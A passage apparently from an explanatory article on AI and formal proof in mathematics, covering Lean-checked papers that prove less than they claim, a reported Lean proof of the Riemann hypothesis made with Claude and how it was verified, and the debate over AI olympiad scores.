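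In around 38 of the papers with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. This problem hardly arises at an olympiad, where the organisers choose the statement and everyone can see it.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Buzzard had used as his example of a ridiculous demand. Alpöge produced the proof with the company's model Claude, and it runs to 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex numbers *s*. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, every *s* at which the function is zero has real part 1/2. This controls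 how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution.

A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers accepted the result. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he built one of these checkers, a new one, after people found a spate of bugs in Lean's core during 2026. The checker comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

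The forecasts that AI was far from research mathematics were wrong. The unit distance result came ten months after the gold-level scores of July 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis came six months after that. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help. Alpöge's proof, however, took months of work with an expert guiding the model.

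Later successes don't prove that the olympiad scores were good evidence at the time. Epoch AI's argument about the 2025 paper still holds, because those successes don't make its five problems any harder. The complaints about translation, extra days, computing power and choosing the best of many attempts are still fair, but only as objections to comparing AI systems with students. They matter far less for an open problem, which has no time limit and allows any number of attempts.

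Buzzard has changed his mind about what AI can do. Introducing a guest post by Taylor (2026), *Lean for the working mathematician*, he wrote that in 2024 he would probably not have believed a description of 2026. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), he is excited about the future of his field but notes that the deepest AI proofs give little clue to where their ideas came from. He cites Peter Scholze's example of elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation whose rank measures how plentiful its rational solutions are. The people who found a curve of rank 29 explained it geometrically, whereas the new curves of ranks 30 and 31 came with only their equations. Alpöge's proof has the same drawback on a larger scale. He released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.
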